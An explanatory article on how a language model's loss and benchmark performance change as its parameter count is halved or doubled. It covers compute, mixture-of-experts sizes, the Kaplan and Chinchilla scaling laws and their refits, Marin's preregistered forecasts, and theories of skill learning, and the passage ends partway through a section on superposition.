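# Predicting how output quality changes with a language model's size

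## What do model size and output quality mean?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models cost more to train and serve, so developers would like to know in advance how much better or worse the answers will be if they change the size.

Since 2020 researchers have fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's average prediction error, or sometimes a test score, to its number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. These formulas have closely forecast the average error of large training runs. The strictest check on them is a preregistered forecast, published before anyone knows the result, because with hindsight a researcher can find a formula to match nearly anything. It is much harder to forecast whether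 a model half the size will still fix a particular bug or get a date right, partly because "size" and "quality" each have several meanings, and a prediction that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During training the model predicts the next token of existing text, over and over for trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct token would have had a slightly higher probability. Each parameter costs about six arithmetic operations per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is therefore roughly

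C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of training tokens. The blogger dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, remarks that the rule fits real training runs very closely, and that it is lucky for everyone that it turned out so simple.

For example, the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 32 billion "activated" parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Six times 32 billion times 15.5 trillion is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The report also lists one trillion parameters for the model, about thirty times as many, and both figures are correct.

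A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large blocks in its layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks only a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are everything the operator has to store. Its active parameters are the smaller share that each token uses, and they largely determine how much computation each token requires.

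Developers can change a model's total parameter count without changing its active count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of reusing scarce training text, pairs dense models with mixture-of-experts models of the same active size. Its largest dense model has 998 million parameters, all of them active. The matching mixture-of-experts model has the same active size but 8.5 billion parameters in total, with four of its 64 experts processing each token. The Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version, which raised the total parameter count while the active count stayed at 33 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

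Most of the largest models with published sizes now use this design. The figures below come from the developers' own documents where these are public: *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on Moonshot AI's newer model, and pages from Alibaba (2026), Microsoft AI (2026) and NVIDIA. The figures for Amazon's model come from the founder's announcement, quoted in Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Those for Mistral's model come from the company documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026).

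| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 3.5% |
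| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |

How models rank by size depends on whether we count total or active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has half as many total parameters as Ergo but the same number of active ones. Dense models remain common at small sizes. For example, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters alongside a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones.

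OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, and outside estimates can be far off even when some details are public. Before Moonshot AI released its technical report, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that Kimi K3 had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number.

### Loss on one sentence

The measure of quality most closely tied to training is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability approaches zero. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

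Treating each word of the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" as one token, two imaginary models might assign the following probabilities to each word, given the words before it.

| Next word | Model A, probability | Model A, loss | Model B, probability | Model B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
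| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Average | | 1.72 | | 1.59 |

Model B has the lower loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is 5.6 for Model A and 4.9 for Model B. A perplexity of 5.6 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.6 equally likely words.

Most of the loss in this example comes from "capital" and "France". No amount of training would remove all of it, since a sentence that starts with "The capital of" could go on to name any country. The irreducible loss is the part that no model could remove. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can estimate it by fitting a scaling law and finding where the curve levels out. dynomight quotes a value of 1.69 nats per token from one widely used fit. The value depends on the text, so it would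 be different for legal contracts than for poems.

Losses per token are hard to compare across developers because companies split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, and each one is harder. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* does this for several open models, in bits per byte (a bit is about 0.69 nats). Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.619 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.678, though the DeepSeek model has nearly three times as many total parameters and only slightly fewer active ones. Magic develops models itself and chose the test text, so the exact gap may partly depend on whose training data most resembled that text, but the model with fewer total parameters still clearly has the lower loss.

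### Loss, benchmark accuracy and human judgement

Hardly anyone uses a model to predict the next token of an existing document. A loss is "just a number", dynomight writes, and what matters is how the model behaves. There are two common ways to measure behaviour. One is benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. The questions may be short puzzles, such as whether the atmosphere of Mars contains all the elements that plants need for photosynthesis, or long assignments, such as repairing a piece of software. The other is human judgement. On Arena, a public site, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking.

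These measures usually move together over large differences in scale, but they often diverge over small ones. One reason is that loss averages over every token, including words like "of", while a test question may depend on just one. If Model B gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.45 in the sentence about Paris, it would answer Lyon when asked for the capital of France, while Model A, with the higher loss, would answer Paris. A real evaluation averages loss over millions of tokens, so a single fact barely affects it.

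Accuracy also has a threshold. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 30% but a wrong answer is still more likely, the model's loss falls while its accuracy stays the same. A little more improvement then makes the right answer the most likely one, and the model gets the question right. This is partly why some abilities look emergent, meaning that they are near zero in smaller models and appear over a narrow range of sizes. On some tasks, scores get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling.

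Training after the main run also affects output quality. Developers usually measure loss on the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and run benchmarks on the finished product, after further training on good answers and on tasks with rewards. Two models with nearly equal loss can therefore get different benchmark scores. Amazon's tests comparing Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version of Kimi K3, are an example. On computer code that should not have been in either model's training data, Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports a loss of 0.1559 nats per byte for Ergo's base model and 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Although Ergo's loss was slightly lower, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and Ergo 74.2%, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Kimi also scored higher on two other coding benchmarks.

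Output quality can rise with no real change in model size, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI kept the model in the same three-trillion-parameter class as Kimi K3 but spent much more compute on the later stages of training. According to the company, in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its score on an internal coding benchmark rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Comparing models of different sizes therefore measures a lot besides size when the models come from different developers or different years.

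Comparisons are cleaner within a model family, a set of models of several sizes that one developer made with nearly the same recipe. Even within a family, measures of quality can disagree. DeepSeek V4 comes as Pro, with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and as Flash, with 284 billion and 13 billion. Pro has the lower loss in Magic's measurements, at 0.678 bits per byte against 0.710. In NVIDIA's comparison table, Pro also leads on GDPVal, a test built from professional work tasks, by 54.6 to 50.2. But Flash leads by 54.2 to 49.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of tasks at a computer's command line, where a prediction based on size alone would have put Pro ahead. A five-point gap on one benchmark could come partly from chance or the test set-up, so it doesn't establish that Flash is better at such work.

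Human judgement also varies with the task. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth on Arena for general text, fourth for building web pages and second for questions about images. People also react to things that tests with fixed answers don't measure, such as tone, length, or whether the model did something nobody asked for. Moonshot AI's launch page for Kimi K3 listed very competitive benchmark results but acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot AI did not quantify the gap, and there may be no good way to do so.

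### Three meanings of "half the parameters"

Model size is just as ambiguous. Chinchilla, a dense model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. "A version with half the parameters" could mean any of the following.

- **A smaller model trained on the same data.** It has 35 billion parameters and reads the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Training costs half as much, and the model is worse because it has less capacity.
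- **A smaller model trained with the same compute.** It has 35 billion parameters and reads 2.8 trillion tokens. Training costs what it did before, and the additional text makes up for some of the lost capacity.
- **An existing model cut down.** Engineers take the finished 70-billion-parameter model and remove half of it, often with some further training to repair the damage.

Chinchilla's history shows how much the distinction matters. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and trained on nearly five times as much text, and dynomight notes that it reached a much lower error with a similar amount of compute. Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount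 of compute. Whether halving a model's size hurts its performance depends greatly on whether it started with more or fewer parameters than that split calls for.

Many developers now train models smaller than compute-optimal because small models cost less to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Kimi K2 on about 480 per active parameter. The comparison is loose because Chinchilla is dense and Kimi K2 is not, but it gives an idea of how much practice has changed.

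Removing parameters from a finished model differs from either kind of retraining. People easily confuse it with quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits but doesn't change the number of parameters. Amazon released Ergo in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, all with 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Mint, the 16-bit version needs 16 graphics processors, the 8-bit version eight, and the 4-bit version four of a recent type. A model described as "a quarter of the size" may therefore have a smaller file but the same number of parameters.

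The stated size of a mixture-of-experts model should specify whether it counts all parameters or only those active for each token. Removing half of the experts roughly halves the total, but the active count stays the same if the router still picks the same number of experts for each token. Halving the number of experts the router picks reduces the computation per token without changing how much memory the model takes up.

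## How much does the loss change when parameters are halved or doubled?

With the training data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, halving Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would raise its loss by about 0.022 nats per token, or a little over 1%. Doubling them would lower the loss by about 0.018 nats per token. These figures come from a formula that researchers have fitted several times, and every fit gives nearly the same two numbers. But if the developer halves the parameters and uses the saved compute to train on more text, some fits predict a lower loss and others a higher one.

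### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When text was plentiful and training ran nearly until the loss stopped falling, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of 0.076. Halving the parameters therefore raises the loss by about 5%, since 2^0.076 is 1.054, and doubling them lowers it by about 5%. The percentage is the same at every size, whether a model shrinks from a billion parameters to 500 million or from 100 billion to 50 billion. The paper reports a similar law for the amount of training text. For a large model trained on a limited dataset, the exponent is 0.095, so halving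 the number of tokens raises the loss by about 7%.

The exponent is more useful than the constant 8.8 × 10¹³, which has no deeper meaning because it depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss once the parameter count is fixed, so the parameter count alone can serve as the measure of size. For example, a model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

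Under a power law of this kind, the predicted loss approaches zero as N grows without limit, but the actual loss can't fall below the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that does have a floor:

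L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- **E** is the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.69 nats.
- **A / N^α** is the penalty for limited size. It is the gap between a perfect predictor and the best predictor that N parameters can represent. They estimated A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- **B / D^β** is the penalty for limited training. The model has seen only D tokens and has had only so many adjustments to its parameters. They estimated B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

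Each doubling of the parameters removes about 21% of the parameter penalty, and each doubling of the tokens removes about 18% of the data penalty, but neither changes the irreducible loss E. As a model grows, the parameter penalty becomes a smaller part of the total loss, so each further doubling of the parameters reduces the loss by a smaller percentage.

With unlimited text, the Chinchilla formula predicts that halving a one-billion-parameter model raises the loss by 4.6%. The 2020 law gives a similar figure, 5%, and this model size is near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the Chinchilla formula gives an increase of only 1.3%. The 2020 law would give an increase of about 0.09 nats at that size, roughly four times the Chinchilla figure. The comparison is rough because the two groups split text into tokens differently, but it shows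 how a power law without a floor can overestimate the increase when extended to models fifty times larger than any in the data.

The exponents are also lower than simple theory would suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results for two-layer networks in which the parameter penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, an exponent of 0.5. At that rate, each doubling of N would remove 29% of the penalty.

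### Why the two studies gave different advice

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor, about 3.2.

Hoffmann's team tested the two recommendations for model size at 10²¹ FLOPs. The predicted optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under their own analysis. They trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They ran the same test at several hundred times the compute by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher.

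*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review that restates both laws, notes that the 2020 recommendation favoured parameters even though loss fell faster with more text than with more parameters. The reason is a separate curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for the number of training steps. On that curve, the extra loss from stopping early shrank very quickly, so longer training soon stopped being worth the compute, and the remaining compute went into model size.

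Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the learning rate had distorted that curve by making short runs look worse than they needed to. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all models, so a loss measured partway through a long run came from a model whose learning rate was still high. A model trained on a short schedule from the start would have reached a lower loss.

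Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table makes up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share of a large model. Leaving it out changes the apparent size of small models much more than large ones, which bends the relationship between size and compute.

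To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, without the embeddings. In this simulation, the best model size grew with compute to a power between 0.74 and 0.78, which is close to Kaplan's 0.73 and higher than the 0.50 reported by Hoffmann's team. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

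Changing the learning rate schedule in these experiments moved the exponent only slightly, and in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. The models were tiny, so the schedule could still matter at larger scales. But the parameter count alone explains most of the disagreement, and given that explanation, the 2020 law is a reasonable local description of small models.

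### Working through the 70-billion-parameter example

For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,868, so the parameter penalty is 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.0835 nats. D^0.28 is about 2,517, which makes the data penalty 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.1632. Adding the irreducible loss gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937 nats per token

Halving the parameters multiplies the parameter penalty by 2^0.34, or 1.266, which raises it to 0.1057, so the loss rises by 0.022 nats. Doubling the parameters divides the penalty by 1.266, which lowers it to 0.0660, so the loss falls by just under 0.018 nats.

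A rise of 0.022 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token falls, on average, by about 2% of its value, for example from 50% to 48.9%. By the formula, even a model with infinitely many parameters, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, would have a loss only 0.0835 nats lower than Chinchilla's. Halving the parameters raises the loss by about a quarter of that amount.

### The 2024 refit

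These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original data were not public, so they took one of the original paper's charts, read the position of each dot from the image file, and converted its colour into a loss. This recovered 245 training runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with extremely little text per parameter and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

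The published constants fit the recovered data badly for two reasons. First, the paper rounded β to 0.28 from 0.2849, the value given in comments in its source files. Because D is so large, this small change raises the data penalty by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens. Second, the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

The early stop also explained why the paper's error margins were so narrow. The paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had around 400.

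*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training with limited text, gives another set of constants. It uses Hoffmann's data for C4, a public collection of web pages, and requires α and β to be equal. The table applies all four sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. All values are in nats per token.

| Constants | E | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Total loss | Parameters halved | Parameters doubled | Parameters halved, tokens doubled |
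|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | +0.022 | −0.018 | −0.007 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | +0.023 | −0.018 | −0.003 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | +0.022 | −0.017 | +0.005 |
| C4 fit | 1.869 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.025 | +0.022 | −0.017 | +0.005 |

The effect of halving or doubling the parameters is nearly the same in every row. All four fits use experiments by the same team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that the fitting errors had little influence on this particular prediction.

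The data penalty is much less certain. In the refit it is less than half the published value, and a higher irreducible loss makes up most of the difference. The runs can't separate the two well, because too little training text and unpredictable text both raise the loss. The refit's estimate of B, the coefficient in the data penalty, is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

This uncertainty affects any comparison between models trained on different amounts of text. The formula puts Gopher's loss 0.057 nats above Chinchilla's with the published constants, but 0.026 nats above it with the refit. Halving Chinchilla's parameters would therefore raise its loss by between two-fifths and nearly nine-tenths of that gap. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, so a difference of a few hundredths of a nat can matter.

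### Halving the parameters at equal compute

Training the 35-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training Chinchilla. Compared with Chinchilla, its parameter penalty is 0.022 nats higher in nearly every fit, while its data penalty is lower by an amount that depends on the constants. With the published, rounded values, the data penalty is 0.029 lower, so the loss is 0.007 lower overall. With the refit, the data penalty is only 0.017 lower, so the loss is 0.005 higher.

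Whether halving Chinchilla's parameters at fixed compute raises or lowers the loss depends on how close the model was to the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. At that split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens lower the loss by the same amount. The gain from 1% more of either is proportional to its exponent times its penalty. The published constants give 0.34 × 0.0835 = 0.028 for parameters and 0.28 × 0.1632 = 0.046 for tokens. By these constants, Chinchilla was too large for its budget, so halving it moves it closer to the best split and lowers the loss. With the refitted constants, both products are 0.028, so Chinchilla was already at the optimum and any move away from it raises the loss.

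Besiroglu and colleagues describe the same conflict in tokens per parameter. The published constants imply that about 70 is best, which contradicts the 20 used for Chinchilla and the results of the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper. The refit implies about 20, in line with the other evidence. This agreement is a good reason to trust the refit's answer of +0.005 over the original −0.007, though both are tiny.

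The best number of tokens per parameter can also change as compute budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so it stays constant if the two exponents are equal. With the published constants, the ratio rises by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute, while with the refit it falls by about 6%. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

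A half-sized model could match the original's loss by training on more text. By the published constants, it would need 2.4 trillion tokens, 1.7 times the original amount, and training would take 16% less compute than Chinchilla used. By the refit, it would need 3.6 trillion tokens and 30% more compute than Chinchilla. Even then, the smaller model's lower running costs may make up for the extra training.

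### Marin's forecasts

All of these calculations describe models that already existed when researchers fitted the formula. In 2026, Marin, a project that develops language models in public, ran a stricter test. It built a set of models called Delphi to find out whether it could use small training runs to predict the results of a much larger one.

Delphi starts with a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete plan for training a model. Every model has the same basic architecture and tokenizer, and trains on the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. The recipe also sets the learning rate by a rule, part of which lowers the rate for longer training runs. For the largest model, this correction alone reduces the rate to about a fifth of the reference value.

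The team then trained models of different sizes at each of several small compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Some were deliberately far from the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. One had 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens, about one per parameter. Such runs help locate the best size by showing how quickly the loss rises when a model is too large for its budget. From the small runs, the team derived a scaling law and published a forecast of its largest model's final loss before training that model.

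According to Marin's model card, that model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens using 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the final run used 300 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast.

An error of 0.2% on a loss of about 2 nats is 0.004 nats. That is about a fifth of the effect of halving Chinchilla's parameters while keeping the training text the same, so a forecast this accurate could predict that effect. It would probably be too inaccurate to show whether a half-sized model trained on twice the text is better or worse, because the fits predict changes of only 0.003 to 0.007 nats. This comparison is rough, since any error common to both models' forecasts would cancel out in the difference. Delphi's forecast was also for a model near the compute-optimal split, and one success doesn't show how often such forecasts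 would miss.

The 0.2% figure applies only to loss. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the mathematics test GSM8K. It first predicts how much probability the model will assign to the right answers, then converts this to a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The team doesn't extrapolate scores directly because they stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the probabilities improve. Researchers have since used Delphi models to make further benchmark forecasts.

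Marin made another forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active ones. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run, which also used 10²³ FLOPs. The finished model's loss was lower than predicted, which is a better result but still a forecasting error.

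The Chinchilla formula needs changes to make this kind of forecast because it has only one variable for model size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes a version that uses active parameters, training tokens and the number of experts.

### What has to stay the same

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that researchers usually fit these laws while keeping the architecture and training data the same. The constants may change with the type of architecture or the range of sizes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that predicting a large model's performance from smaller models typically requires them all to belong to one family. The prediction of 0.022 nats therefore applies only to two versions of Chinchilla.

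Training also has to be equally well tuned at every size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning the learning rate for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the loss. They also got lower losses with AdamW than with Adam, the older algorithm used to adjust Gopher's parameters. If a developer tunes the large model carefully and the small one carelessly, part of the gap between their losses will come from the tuning, but in the formula all of it will appear as an effect of size.

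Hoffmann's team repeated part of its analysis with models trained on C4 and on computer code. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code, so the advice about splitting a compute budget carried over fairly well. The loss itself still depends on the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested their models on other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in step with the loss on the training text. If that holds for larger models, halving the parameters should have a similar effect on the loss for text that differs somewhat from the training data.

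The formula also assumes that most of the text is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues claimed that their results don't depend on the dataset as long as training goes through the text no more than once. Chinchilla's training went through the Wikipedia articles about 3.4 times, but they made up only 1% of its training data.

### Why fitting the curve is difficult

Researchers mostly fit scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* describes this division as the core of a scaling law. To choose it, researchers need to know where the loss is lowest, and a small error barely raises the loss because the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. To predict the loss itself, they also need to know the height of the curve, including the irreducible loss.

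A common way to find the model size with the lowest loss is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, plot loss against the logarithm of size, and fit a parabola. A parabola is symmetrical, but the Chinchilla curve generally isn't, because the penalties for too few parameters and too little text grow at different rates. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this mismatch biases the answer even on artificial data with no noise. Using published data for Meta's Llama 3, the paper estimated that the method would make a model too small for its training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, wasting 6.5% of that compute, or about $1.4 million.

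The range of model sizes also affects the result. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to the small, medium and large runs separately, they got different predictions. The trend curved slightly, which suggested that even smaller models might be best at large budgets, but they left this for later work. They also had to choose how much weight to give runs that fit poorly. When they gave these runs more weight, the formula matched the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones badly.

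Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey the field in *(Mis)Fitting* and find that the equation, the training set-up and the optimization method all vary between studies, and that each can change the conclusions. A difference between two published scaling laws may therefore come mostly from these choices rather than from the models.

A close fit to past runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes Hoffmann's data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its errors in predicting the larger runs grew as the gap in compute widened. Delphi's forecast held up over a 300-fold gap, probably in part because Marin designed its small runs for forecasting and tuned every model by the same rules. A developer who fits the formula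 to a collection of old training runs should expect larger errors than Delphi's.

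## Why can the average improve smoothly while single abilities jump?

Different changes in a model can lower its average loss by the same amount. A larger model could have a 1% lower loss because it predicts every token slightly better, or because it predicts a few tokens well that a smaller model gets badly wrong. Researchers have developed a theory around each possibility. Both theories reproduce the smooth curves of the scaling laws, but they make different predictions about how a single ability changes when a developer halves or doubles the model's size.

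A test that marks answers only as right or wrong can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Researchers still disagree about how many of the reported jumps are caused by this kind of scoring.

### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a model learns comes in small indivisible units called quanta. A unit might be a fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers, and a model has either learned it or not. (This is unrelated to the quantization that stores parameters with fewer digits.) In this account, models learn the most frequently useful units first, and a larger model has room for more of them.

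The theory also assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, with the k-th most common skill helping with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the number of parameters, N, doubles the number of skills, and the loss above the irreducible level is proportional to 1/N^α.

Suppose α is 0.34, the value of the parameter exponent in the Chinchilla formula, and a missing skill adds 2 nats to the loss on every token that needs it.

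| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Extra loss, average over all tokens | Extra loss on tokens that need skill number 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0% | 0.201 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.159 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 6.3% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4.9% | 0.099 | 0 |

Each doubling of model size removes 21% of the extra loss, as in the Chinchilla formula, but skill number 1,500 is either entirely missing or entirely present. Only about one token in 64,000 needs this skill, so learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00003 nats. That drop is too small to see on a loss curve, and the curve can't be used to predict when a model will learn the skill.

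Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small neural network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, their average loss fell roughly as a power law, while each puzzle tended to go from unsolved to solved at its own particular size. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the data to suit it.

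Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens of real text. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes many skills at once, much as many genes influence a person's height. They concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

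"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to identify individual skills. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, calculated how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on each token, and grouped tokens with similar patterns. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The prediction uses Pythia's loss exponent of 0.083, which is close to that of the 2020 law. The Chinchilla exponent would have predicted −1.34, which is also within the margin of error, so this measurement is weak support for any particular version of the theory.

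The theory fits the effect of training length less well than the effect of model size. With a parameter exponent of 0.34, it predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. Hoffmann's team published 0.28, and the 2024 refit gives nearly equal exponents for parameters and data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, but that model doesn't fully describe scaling either.

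Skills may also depend on one another, which the original theory does not account for. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned the components of a task before the whole task. It also cites a study in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden by the average. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to scarce training text. Repeating the same text adds no new examples of rare skills, so more parameters help only if the text contains enough examples of the skills the model would learn next.

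If the theory is right, a model half the size would lack only the larger model's rarest skills. Performance would then improve suddenly with size on a task that depends on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually on a task that draws on skills of many different frequencies. A researcher who knew how often a skill is useful in the training text could estimate the size at which a model would learn it, but no one has a reliable way to measure that frequency for a real ability.

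### Features that share the same space

The other theory starts from how a model stores what it has learned. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Features, such as words or concepts, correspond to directions in the space these numbers describe. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a vocabulary alone can have more than 50,000 tokens. The directions therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, an active feature slightly activates unrelated ones.

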